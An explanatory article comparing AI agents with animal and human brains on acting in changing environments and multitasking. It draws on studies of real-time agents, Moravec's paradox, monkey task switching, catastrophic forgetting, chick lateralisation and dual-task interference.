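# Where AI systems still fall behind brains: acting in a changing world and doing several things at once

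## What is being compared, and three meanings of multitasking

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat trained people on many tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. But neuroscientists and roboticists still point to two abilities in which animals and humans seem to be ahead. One is acting flexibly in an environment that keeps changing, such as a street, a kitchen or a game that doesn't pause while the player thinks. The other is doing several tasks at once.

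Both claims usually reach the public in shortened form. In 2025 ScienceAlert quoted Tim Buschman, a Princeton neuroscientist whose team had studied monkeys doing three related tasks. He said the best AI models can match or beat people on individual tasks but "struggle to learn and perform many different tasks". In June 2026 the news agency AFP reported, in an article carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, that humanoid robots still cannot multitask. AFP meant that the robots are a long way from doing many different jobs on command.

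Neither statement is about doing two things at once, though many readers will think they are, because that is what "multitasking" means in ordinary speech.

### Three abilities under one word

Multi-task learning means training one system to do many tasks, one at a time. The trained system is like a person who has learned to cook, drive and play the piano, and does each at a different time.

Task switching means stopping one task and starting another, as when an office worker leaves a spreadsheet to answer the phone and then goes back to it. Switching usually slows people's reactions and makes them less accurate, according to *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, which discusses operators who must move between the many subsystems of a cockpit.

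Concurrent multitasking means that one agent carries out two or more tasks over the same stretch of time. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Talking while walking is a common example, also used in *The State-of-the-art of Research into Human Multitasking* (Johannsen, Müller and colleagues, 2021). *Attention in our digital ecosystem* mentions a harder one from early research on divided attention, in which people read a story while writing down dictated words. The restriction to one agent matters for software because two copies of a program can split two jobs between them without either copy doing both.

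Psychologists test task switching and concurrent multitasking with different designs. In a task-switching study, each trial presents one stimulus, and the experimenter compares trials on which the task changes with trials on which it repeats. In a dual-task study, each trial presents two stimuli, and the experimenter varies the delay between them to change how much the tasks overlap. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* points out that the task-switching design cannot measure the effects of overlap, because participants always finish one task before they begin the next. Psychologists still call both multitasking. Johannsen and colleagues define the term broadly, as a condition in which the mental processes of several tasks overlap in time. They note that switching resembles a dual task because it activates competing sets of task rules in working memory.

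"Task" is difficult to define precisely, as Strobach, Wendt and Janczyk (2018) acknowledge in *Multitasking*. Driving could count as one task or as three (steering, watching the mirrors, braking). A workable convention is to count two activities as separate tasks when a person or machine can do each alone and an observer can score each alone. This also makes it possible to measure a dual-task cost, the loss of speed or accuracy on one task when a second is done alongside it. People typically show such costs, Strobach and colleagues write, so the brain is not a model of effortless multitasking.

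Distinguishing the three abilities makes the popular claims easier to judge. The same language model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a report, so performing many tasks one at a time no longer separates AI from brains, at least for text-based work. Robots are further behind, even when they do tasks one at a time.

Buschman's remark is stronger when applied to learning many tasks. ScienceAlert connects it to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill when it trains on a new one. The article's claim that neural networks cannot learn consecutive tasks without forgetting the previous one is too broad. Developers largely avoid the problem by mixing many tasks into the same training run, which is how language models learned to do so many different things. Forgetting is still a problem when a network learns tasks one after another without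 the old training material, which is mostly how animals have to learn.

### Four parts of flexible interaction

"Flexible interaction" is at least as vague as "multitasking", but it has four parts that a test can measure separately. For example, a person cooking in someone else's kitchen needs all four.

The cook has to perceive changes in the scene, such as the pan starting to smoke or a child walking in. An AI system that interprets single photographs well may still lose track of what moved and when.

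The cook also has to act in time. Lifting the pan ten seconds late is a failure even if lifting it was the right decision. The delay between an observation and the action chosen in response to it is called latency. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) stresses that hazards and opportunities appear while an agent is still reasoning. Sometimes it is better to think longer and accept a missed opportunity, so acting in time requires deciding how long to think as well as being fast.

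Another ability is finding out how an unfamiliar environment works, for instance which knob controls which burner. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) uses a text-only test of this kind. An agent serves simulated bank customers without knowing the bank's rules, and must discover both the rules and its own tools by searching about 700 policy documents. In published results, frontier models (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) complete around 25% of tasks on a single attempt. When testers put the relevant documents straight into the model's instructions, the best models still complete only about 40%. Having to search therefore lowers the success rate by roughly 15 percentage points, and most of the failures have some other cause. Reporting only the 25% would make the models look much worse at discovery than they are.

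Last, the cook has to cope with new objects and conditions, such as a heavier pan or a lower shelf. Success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data is called transfer. In 1991, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the example of a household robot that lacks it because it runs a rigid program. The robot bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a particular kitchen, and the owner must either find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix.

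These parts can fail independently. A system may interpret a scene perfectly but react slowly, or react quickly but be unable to operate an unfamiliar appliance.

### How a language-model agent acts

By itself, a language model only turns text (and, in many models, images) into more text. Developers make it an agent by putting it inside a harness, software that feeds the model observations, keeps its history and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens one after another. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the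 harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle of observing, generating and acting repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model ends the turn by writing a message to the user.

In this standard loop, the model gets new information about the world only when the harness appends it, which doesn't happen while the model is generating. This does little harm in programming, because the files usually don't change in the meantime.

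*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between synchronous and real-time environments. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the environment at step *t*, *a*ₜ the agent's action, and *T* the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. A synchronous environment computes *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) only after the agent has delivered *a*ₜ, however long that takes. A real-time environment updates at a fixed interval Δ. If the action isn't ready by then, the environment applies an empty action instead: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, null). When Δ is large enough for the agent always to finish in time, the real-time case becomes the synchronous one. When Δ is small, the agent can be reasoning about a state that no longer exists. In Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, it might plan a route through a gap in the traffic that has since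 closed.

Schneider and colleagues attribute turn-based behaviour to training, because agents practise on coding, mathematics and computer use, where the environment waits for them to act. Their own experiment supports this. They trained one version of a four-billion-parameter model on Frogger and Snake games that waited for its moves, and another on games that ran against a clock. For the second version, they also let new observations into its reasoning and gradually tightened the clock. When they cut the interval between game updates from 400 generated tokens to 50, the first version lost at least 97% of its reward, while the second lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised. Two simple games can't settle much about frontier models, but the result suggests that turn-based behaviour comes partly from how developers train these models and the software they build around them, and is not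 a fixed property of the network.

The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed while people use it. According to Tablan and colleagues, this is because updating them takes training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting and requires new evaluation and safety checks each time. With fixed weights, an agent that works out a difficult request today has to work it out again when the same request comes back tomorrow.

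A model with fixed weights can still learn to some extent from whatever is in its prompt, including its own earlier mistakes, until the history grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Developers can also attach an external memory. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes one, report that an agent with notes from earlier attempts, including the correct solution after each failure, solved 22 of 84 banking tasks that it had never solved without them. Each task appeared four times in the same form, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can remember a solution and gives little evidence about whether it could adapt to a different bank.

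A nervous system has no comparable pause between observing and acting. The retina keeps signalling edges and motion while an animal makes a decision. Circuits in the spinal cord and cerebellum adjust a person's stride while other regions put together a sentence, and connections between neurons change during the activity, with no separate training phase. But the chips that run a language model also perform enormous numbers of operations in parallel, and some psychological theories hold that at least one stage of human thought handles only one thing at a time. The clearest difference is that animals keep sensing, moving and learning while they think.

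### Moravec's paradox

The idea that acting is harder for machines than reasoning is much older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates it with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

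*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the history behind the observation. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized machines from Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves, and the best robotic device available for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

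He explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. They think it is harder than perception because everyone can perceive, while in reasoning they had no competitor until recently. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* makes the same point about current AI, which can pass the bar exam but cannot stalk an antelope or spin a web.

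The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), accepts the evolutionary explanation but also attributes the paradox to scarce data. Nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, partly because everyone knows how and partly because nobody can put it into words. If data is the obstacle, then unlike on the evolutionary explanation, the gap should shrink as companies record more robot and human movement, an outcome in which Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest.

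Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. He argues that nobody has tested it and that its examples come from a biased selection. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example until a breakthrough around 2012 and 2013, after which people stopped mentioning it. The objection doesn't change what current robots can do, but it weakens the case for using the paradox to forecast progress. It is also a reason against picking tasks for a comparison because AI is known to fail at them.

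### Rules for a fair comparison

A machine and a brain can be compared only on the same task, with the same goal and scoring. The antelope example fails this test for a language model, which has no body to move. Less obvious mismatches are common. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), which tests agents on 100 small video games, found that the most powerful agents, when allowed to write code, wrote programs that avoided the need to perceive and act in real time. Writing such a program is a different task from playing the game with a joystick, as a person does.

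The time limit has to be the same too, and the result depends heavily on how time is counted. A wall clock keeps the environment running while the model computes, and a paused clock freezes it until the model acts. A token clock, which Schneider and colleagues use, advances the environment by a fixed amount for each token the model generates, so the result does not depend on hardware speed. *ARE* (2025), which simulates the apps on a phone, uses a mixed arrangement in which time runs while the agent works on a request and stops while it waits for the user. *Gym-Anything-RT* can run the same game live, slowed down or paused. Slowness explains much of the gap if a model fails live but succeeds when the game waits, while a faster chip is unlikely to help a model that fails either way.

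Both sides should get the same information. Carnegie Mellon's chess computers received moves through a keyboard, so they didn't have to recognize the pieces on a board. A model that receives a written list of objects has a similar advantage over a person who sees only the screen. Years of playing similar games also give a person an advantage over a model without that experience. Studies can rarely equalize prior experience, so they should at least report it, along with the number of practice attempts.

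Finally, the comparison needs a stated human or animal baseline, measured under the same conditions rather than assumed from how easy the task seems for people. It also matters whether the people were experts or beginners. For concurrent multitasking, the baseline has to include each task alone as well as both together. Suppose a model scores 90 on a task alone and 60 with a second task added, while a person scores 60 and then 54. The model still scores higher, but its score fell by a third and the person's by only a tenth. Which of them did better depends on whether the question was about ability at the task or about how much performance drops when a second task is added.

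## Monkeys that switch between three tasks

Buschman's remark about AI appeared in coverage of a study from his laboratory. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two adult male rhesus macaques to classify a coloured shape on a screen by moving their eyes to one of four targets. The colours ranged from red to green, and the shapes ranged from what the researchers called a "bunny" to a "tee". Many stimuli were blends, so the monkeys had to decide which end of the range each was closer to.

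The right answer depended on which of three tasks was in force:

| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it must look |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

C1 combines the colour judgement of C2 with the eye movements of S1. If the brain builds tasks out of reusable parts, brain activity during C1 should contain parts of the activity seen during the other two tasks.

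The monkeys did one task per block of trials. Once an animal got about 70% right over the last 102 trials (51 for C2), a flashing yellow screen and a 50-second pause signalled a change, but no cue identified the next task. The response directions always changed between blocks, so the block after S1 or C1 was always C2. After C2, the next task could be S1 or C1, and the monkey had to work out which from the juice it earned. On most trials the shape and colour rules required opposite eye movements, so an animal using the wrong rule usually looked in the wrong direction.

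Fifteen trials after a switch, the monkeys were right about 85% of the time on C2, 62% on C1 and 47% on S1. They needed about 75 trials to reach 77% on C1 and 71% on S1.

The monkeys already knew all three tasks, one after 36 months of training and the other after 60, and had to work out which task applied. Tafazoli and colleagues stress that this differs from learning from scratch. Each trial had one stimulus and required one judgement, so the experiment tests task switching and doesn't measure how much performance drops when two tasks are done at once.

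### Neural subspaces

The researchers lowered electrodes into five brain areas and recorded 1,081 neurons over 34 sessions. Nearly half (480) were in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps hold rules and plans in mind. The others were in the frontal eye fields (149), which help control eye movements; the parietal cortex (64); a part of the temporal cortex that helps recognise objects (239); and the striatum (149), a deeper structure involved in choosing actions.

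In every area, individual neurons responded to several things, such as both colour and the direction of the coming eye movement. A burst of activity from one such neuron is therefore much more ambiguous than the pattern across many neurons. A neural subspace is the part of that pattern that carries a particular piece of information.

Three imaginary neurons, A, B and C, can illustrate what a colour subspace is. During C2, their firing rates in spikes per second are (30, 10, 5) for a red stimulus and (10, 30, 5) for a green one. A minus B is +20 for red and −20 for green, so the difference identifies the colour, and C doesn't help. Each list of rates is also a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. The red and green points differ only in the direction (1, −1, 0), and the line through them is the colour subspace. Activity can change in other directions, for example when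 C fires more, without moving the point along that line.

A decoder is a program that learns such a rule from examples. The decoders in this study computed *f*(**x**) = **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of firing rates, **w** lists one weight per neuron, and *b* is a constant. They output one category when *f* was positive and the other when it was negative. In the example, **w** = (1, −1, 0) and *b* = 0.

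To test for reuse, the researchers trained a decoder on one task and applied it unchanged to another. Suppose the imaginary neurons respond during C1 with (28, 12, 20) to red and (12, 28, 20) to green. Neuron C is now much more active, but A minus B is still +16 for red and −16 for green, so the old decoder classifies every colour correctly. The two tasks then have a shared representation of colour, a pattern of activity used in both. But suppose C1 had produced (20, 20, 30) for red and (20, 20, 10) for green. A new decoder could read the colour from neuron C, but the old one would get zero for both colours and perform at chance. Each task would then have its own colour subspace.

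The monkeys' prefrontal cortex represented colour in a similar way in C1 and C2. A decoder trained on colour in C2 could read colour in C1, starting 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and a decoder trained on C1 worked on C2. The decoders can't have relied on the planned eye movement, because the two tasks required different ones. A decoder trained on eye-movement direction in S1 also worked in C1, and this held in all five areas. But colour decoders transferred less well, and later, in the other cortical areas, and not at all in the striatum, even though the striatum did contain information about colour.

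A successful decoder shows that information is present in a common format, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. The patterns were also partly artificial, because each combined neurons recorded on different days. The paper has some evidence that the brain does use the shared format. During C1, the strength of the colour signal on a trial predicted the strength of the response signal slightly later, for the directions that C1 uses but not for those that C2 uses. That analysis used 63 neurons from one monkey.

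### How the animal's guess about the task changes the signals

S1 and C1 use the same two targets, so the monkeys have to choose where to look by shape in S1 and by colour in C1. Tafazoli and colleagues found that the brain strengthened the relevant signals and weakened the irrelevant ones, rather than giving each task its own representations, as months of training might have led it to do.

To show this, they needed to measure which task the animal thought it was doing, which they call its belief. They trained a decoder to tell S1 from C1 using only prefrontal activity from just before a stimulus appeared. The training examples came from the ends of blocks, when the monkeys were performing well. They then applied the decoder to the early part of C1 blocks.

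The result depended on which task the monkey had done before the intervening C2 block. If it had been S1, the decoder identified the task as C1 in only 42% of cases over the first 40 trials, a slight lean towards S1, and in 54% by trial 110. The figure for the first 40 trials was 67% if the earlier task had been C1. The monkeys had apparently carried their estimate of the task through the C2 block, and when it was right they also performed about 10 percentage points better over the first 20 trials.

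As the estimate shifted from S1 to C1, the accuracy of a colour decoder trained on C2 rose from 64% to 69%, while that of a shape decoder trained on S1 fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. In the imaginary neurons, the gap between red and green grew along the same line, while the gap between the shapes shrank. The paper measures this balance with a compression index, the logarithm of the ratio of the colour gap to the shape gap. The index is zero when the gaps are equal, and it rose as the monkeys discovered they were in C1. Signals for the unused eye-movement directions faded much faster, within three to six trials, probably because the animals could expect the directions to change after every block.

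These shifts are a few percentage points, and the evidence is correlational. Nobody silenced the colour subspace to test whether that would impair performance on both C1 and C2 but not S1.

The study also leaves open whether shared parts make a new task quicker to learn, a question Tafazoli and colleagues list for future work. The researchers began recording only when the monkeys could already do several blocks a day. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed two macaques from their first session on a task and found that prefrontal activity varied in fewer independent directions as they learned it.

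Evidence about new combinations comes mainly from people. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which volunteers can respond correctly on the first trial to new combinations of familiar rules, stimuli and responses. Decoders trained on scans of their lateral prefrontal cortex can identify the same components in familiar and new combinations, so the brain seems to reuse these components even in tasks that a person has never done.

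### One memory circuit for tones and plans

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, found another kind of reuse in mice. A mouse heard a high or low tone, waited a second, heard another tone and waited again. It then had to lick a spout if the tones matched and hold still if they didn't. The mice were right 76% of the time. A mouse had to remember the first tone during the first wait, but during the second wait it needed to remember only whether to lick.

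The team recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the parietal cortex. A prefrontal decoder trained to distinguish high from low tones during the first wait could also predict, during the second, whether the mouse would lick. Each tone led to a lick about half the time, so the decoder wasn't just picking up a leftover memory of the sound. Mice whose two memory subspaces overlapped more also tended to perform better. The monkeys had reused a representation of specific content, the colour category, while the mice seem to have reused an operation, holding something in memory, for two kinds of content.

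*Nature Neuroscience* published the study in August 2026. In a news article carried by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Buschman concluded more broadly that an animal does not need to build a new memory circuit for every task. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the mice learned a single task and reused the memory circuit between two moments of the same trial. When the researchers used light to silence the whole prefrontal or parietal area, accuracy fell at almost every stage. They still plan to silence the specific groups of neurons involved, which would be a more direct test.

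### Artificial networks reuse components too

ScienceAlert wrote that the monkeys' brains were flexible in a way that even the best AI models can't match. Tafazoli and colleagues didn't test a frontier model or compare the monkeys with any other AI system on the same tasks. The team found the overlap using electrodes, not brain scans as the article says. The experiment also didn't examine how monkeys adapt to challenges they haven't seen before, although the article says the result explains this.

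The paper's abstract describes artificial networks trained on several tasks as reusing representations and computations, and raises the question of whether the brain does the same. This is close to the opposite of the claim that AI falls behind brains at doing several things at once.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) is one of the studies behind that statement. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another, on 15 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals. In some tasks the network had to remember a direction and respond towards it, and in others it had to respond in the opposite direction. The tasks that required remembering a direction shared one component, a ring of stable activity states with a place for each direction. When the researchers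 disabled the units behind a component, performance fell on the tasks that needed it and stayed largely the same on the others. Much larger networks also shared components, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether components learned on earlier tasks speed up learning a new one, which the monkey study did not. They trained a network on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They then taught it this last task by training only the input connections that signalled the task, leaving all the internal connections unchanged. The network learned quickly, and two well-chosen earlier tasks were enough preparation, one that involved responding in the opposite direction and one that involved remembering. Without earlier practice at reversing direction, learning was slow or failed. The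 method also worked poorly for some tasks that needed a component unlike any the network already had.

Networks also shared parts selectively in newer work. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks, each trained on five types of choice task. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which relied on working memory, used a nearly separate one.

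Reusing components therefore doesn't distinguish brains from artificial networks. Driscoll's networks received a signal identifying the current task on every trial, while the monkeys had to infer the task from rewards.

### What happens to old skills

That leaves catastrophic forgetting as a possible difference. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on recovering damaged capabilities without retraining, still cites them.

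A network with two weights can show how training on one task damages performance on another. Let the output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Task A requires an output of 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the network has learned to solve it with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1. Task B requires an output of 3 when the input is (1, 0). Training on B alone changes only *w*₁, because the other input is zero, and stops when *w*₁ reaches 3. The network now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on task A, and this error went uncorrected because the training measured only errors on B. Setting *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would have solved both tasks, and training that alternates between A and B finds those values, which is why mixing tasks in one training run works so well.

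Buschman's monkeys had mixed practice too. On an average recording day, they did nearly three blocks each of S1 and C1 and more than five of C2. No task went unpractised long enough to show whether the animals would forget it, so the study isn't evidence that brains avoid such forgetting.

People don't always avoid it. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 volunteers where imaginary plants grow on a planet in summer and winter. A hidden rule connected the seasons. For example, the winter location might always be 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. The volunteers then learned new plants whose rule was the same, or differed by 30 or 180 degrees, and afterward they were retested on the old plants. Each volunteer had a matching artificial network that went through the same trials in the same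 order.

Both people and networks did better at first on the new plants when the rules were similar. But both also applied the new rule to the old plants more often after a 30-degree change than after a 180-degree one. The networks in the 30-degree group lost the old rule completely, while the people varied. Some, whom the paper calls lumpers, reused what they knew and suffered more interference. Others, the splitters, kept the tasks apart but gained less from their earlier learning. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference in both brains and a network when tasks were similar but not identical. The networks in Holton's study were tiny and the training lasted a few hundred trials, so the result is weak evidence about skills that people keep for decades.

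People also seem to cope better with learning tasks in separate blocks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* re-analysed an experiment in which volunteers accepted or rejected pictures of trees based on their leaves in one garden and their branches in another. Those who practised in one garden at a time did better on a later mixed test than those whose practice was mixed from the start. An ordinary network usually needs mixed practice.

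Forgetting has become more manageable in current AI models, but according to *MSSR* (2026), language models still often lose earlier skills when developers fine-tune them (train them further) on one task after another. One remedy is to protect the weights that matter most for old skills, but these are hard to identify reliably among billions. *MSSR* describes replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training, as more practical. Replay works only if someone has kept those examples or can produce substitutes.

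Some recent models forget much less than earlier research would suggest. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) trained a model on one set of medical images and text, then on another from a different branch of medicine. With its method, accuracy on the first set fell by only 5% after 15 passes through the second. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trained them on one task after another by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and found little forgetting even without special protection. The forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several conditions, including the use of a large pretrained model. How much a network forgets therefore seems to depend heavily on its size and training. Developers are still working on repairs, and *HyperRepair*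 (October 2026) is about recovering general capabilities that language models have lost through fine-tuning.

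## Animals and people doing two things at once

The monkeys in Buschman's experiment had to make only one judgement at a time. Some of the best-known evidence on doing two things at once comes from young chickens. A chick has to look down for food while watching for hawks overhead.

In 2004, Rogers, Zucca and Vallortigara studied this problem by comparing chicks that had received light inside the egg with chicks whose eggs had stayed in the dark (reviewed with related work in Rogers, 2021, *Brain Lateralization and Cognitive Capacity*). Shortly before hatching, a chick embryo lies with its right eye towards the shell and its left eye towards its body, so light coming through the shell mainly reaches the right eye. The pathway from that eye to the forebrain then develops more connections than the pathway from the left eye. As little as two hours of light is enough, according to *Prenatal light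 exposure affects number sense and the mental number line*.

A chick's eyes are on the sides of its head, and each sends signals mainly to the opposite half of the brain. In chicks exposed to light before hatching, the left half (right eye) specialises in picking out food, and the right half (left eye) in reacting to predators. Biologists call this lateralisation. Chicks from eggs kept in the dark lack it in these visual tasks, so researchers can compare the two kinds of brain without surgery.

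In the experiment, the chicks searched for grain scattered among pebbles while the silhouette of a predator passed overhead. The light-exposed chicks learned to find the grain, but the dark-incubated chicks didn't, and their pecking got worse during the test. They also took longer to notice the predator, and after seeing it they gave more distress calls and had more trouble going back to their food. *Hemispheric specialization and dual processing* (2005) found the same impairment and traced the light-exposed chicks' advantage to the light that had reached the right eye.

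The dark-incubated chicks might be bad at noticing predators whatever else they are doing. An experiment with marmosets, which Rogers also describes, had a control for this. Marmosets with a stronger hand preference, an indirect sign of lateralisation, noticed a stuffed bird or a model snake sooner while they were searching for mealworms, but no sooner when they weren't feeding. Lateralisation isn't always an advantage, though. Topminnows (small fish) with a weaker side bias do better when they have to attend equally to both sides.

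### The 2025 chick study

Broekmeulen, Gebhardt-Henrich and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of light-exposure during late incubation and early feeding*, ran a similar test on 128 chicks of an egg-laying breed. Half came from eggs kept in the light for the last three days of incubation, and half from eggs kept in the dark for those days. Within each half, some chicks had food and water as soon as they hatched and the others had to wait.

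At 10 to 13 days old, each chick entered a small arena hungry, with a companion from the same pen. Chick feed was scattered over the pebbled floor. After the chick pecked five times, a wooden model of a predator with an 11-centimetre wingspan passed overhead on a zipline every 18 seconds, 20 times in all.

The light-incubated chicks took 41% as long to spot the predator. The paper calls them "41.2% faster", but its reported ratio of 0.412 means the delay was about 59% shorter. They also took about half as long to start pecking again. Early access to food had no clear effect on either delay.

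Other results didn't fit so well. A lateralised chick should favour its left eye for watching predators. That eye spotted the predator first in 64% of the light-incubated chicks and 52% of the dark-incubated chicks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The light-incubated chicks went back to pecking sooner but didn't eat more. In a later test without a predator, 83% of them and 84% of the dark-incubated chicks could still pick out the food, whereas Rogers reports that dark-incubated chicks in the earlier work remembered nothing the next day. Broekmeulen and colleagues suggest the chicks may have learned from their companions. The researchers also didn't test how quickly the chicks noticed the predator when they weren't feeding, so the study doesn't measure a dual-task cost.

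It is also unclear how much the two activities overlap. Hirnstein and colleagues (2008) distinguish a strong version of the theory, in which both halves of the brain always work at the same time, from a weak one, in which they sometimes work together and sometimes take turns. They write that animal studies up to then had used designs that match the weak version. The chicks in the 2025 study could watch for danger while feeding, but most of them stopped pecking to deal with the predator when they first saw it.

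### The psychological refractory period

People have trouble doing two things at once even when both are very easy. Suppose a volunteer has to say whether a tone is high or low, and also press one key for a large circle and another for a small one. If the circle appears just after the tone, the key press comes late. Telford first showed such a delay in 1931 (Pashler, 1994, *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*). He named it the psychological refractory period, after the brief period in which a nerve cell that has just fired does not respond normally to another signal.

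Pashler explains the delay with a central bottleneck. Each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. The volunteer can perceive the circle while still choosing what to say about the tone, and can speak while pressing a key, but can't choose both responses at the same time.

In a made-up example, perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing takes 200 and responding takes 100, so either task alone takes 400. The tone sounds at time zero and the circle appears 100 milliseconds later.

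- From 0 to 100 milliseconds, the volunteer perceives the tone.
- From 100 to 300, the volunteer chooses the word. During the first half of this period, the volunteer also perceives the circle.
- From 200 to 300, the circle task waits.
- From 300 to 500, the volunteer chooses the key, and finishes saying the word at 400.
- From 500 to 600, the volunteer presses the key.

The reaction to the tone takes 400 milliseconds, the same as when the volunteer does that task alone. The reaction to the circle takes 500, counted from when the circle appeared, so the dual-task cost is 100 milliseconds. The cost depends on the gap between the two signals (all times are in milliseconds):

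| Gap between tone and circle | Volunteer has perceived the circle | Choice of key begins | Key press is complete | Reaction time to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| 50 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 550 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| 200 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 400 |
| 300 | 400 | 400 | 700 | 400 |

With a gap of *g* milliseconds, the reaction time to the circle is 400 + max(0, 200 − *g*) milliseconds. Below 200 milliseconds, each millisecond cut from the gap adds one to the reaction time, so a graph of reaction time against the gap has a slope of −1. Pashler reports that real data often come close to this slope, while the response to the earlier signal often changes little.

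The model makes other testable predictions. If the choice about the tone takes 50 milliseconds longer and the gap is short, both responses should come 50 milliseconds later. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller, where a slow customer also delays the next one. But if the circle is harder to see and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response to it should come no later when the gap is 50 milliseconds. The volunteer perceives the circle at 200 milliseconds instead of 150, but can't begin choosing a key until 300 anyway.

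Pashler also considers simpler explanations. The delay appears when people respond with a hand and a foot, a hand and the eyes, or the voice and a foot, so it isn't just a clash between two hand movements. It also appears when one signal is a sound and the other a light. Surprise can't explain it either, since the delay remains in tasks that involve a choice even when the gap between the signals is always the same, and it nearly disappears when people can ignore the earlier signal.

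### One bottleneck or several resources

Another theory is that people divide a limited capacity between tasks. In the example with no gap, both choices could run together at half speed, from 100 to 500 milliseconds, and both responses would be complete at 600. The reaction to the circle would take as long as in the bottleneck model, but the reaction to the tone would take 600 milliseconds instead of 400. Researchers therefore have to measure the reaction to the tone to tell the theories apart.

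*Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* describes the bottleneck as a special case of sharing, in which all central capacity goes to one task and then to the other. The paper presents this as the simplest explanation when the instructions prioritize the earlier task. That leaves open how people divide their capacity when the instructions prioritize neither task.

A related theory holds that people have several separate resources, and that tasks interfere when they need the same one. This explains why the combination of tasks matters so much. For example, reading a message while driving requires the eyes to be in two places, but listening to one doesn't. Using separate senses and limbs doesn't prevent interference, though, as the experiments with voices and feet show, so the theory must still include a resource that nearly all choices share. Pashler also notes a kind of interference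 besides the bottleneck, which occurs when two tasks both involve difficult perception and depends on whether they use the same sense.

Pashler also discusses cross-talk, in which two tasks interfere because they involve similar information. Related network theories attribute such conflicts to shared representations. People might then work on one task at a time to avoid mixing them up. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes some theories that go further and treat the whole bottleneck as a strategy. If those theories are right, the brain could do more in parallel than these experiments suggest, and the measured drop in performance would partly reflect caution.

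### Walking, driving and talking on the phone

These limits are easy to miss in everyday life. People talk while they drive and chew gum while they walk, usually without feeling that one activity interferes with the other. Pashler suggests that even continuous activities may need the bottleneck only occasionally. Someone talking while walking along an even path has few choices to make about walking, and can make them during pauses in the conversation.

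Short delays also matter less in some activities than in others. Nobody notices if an answer comes 200 milliseconds late, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers more than five metres in that time.

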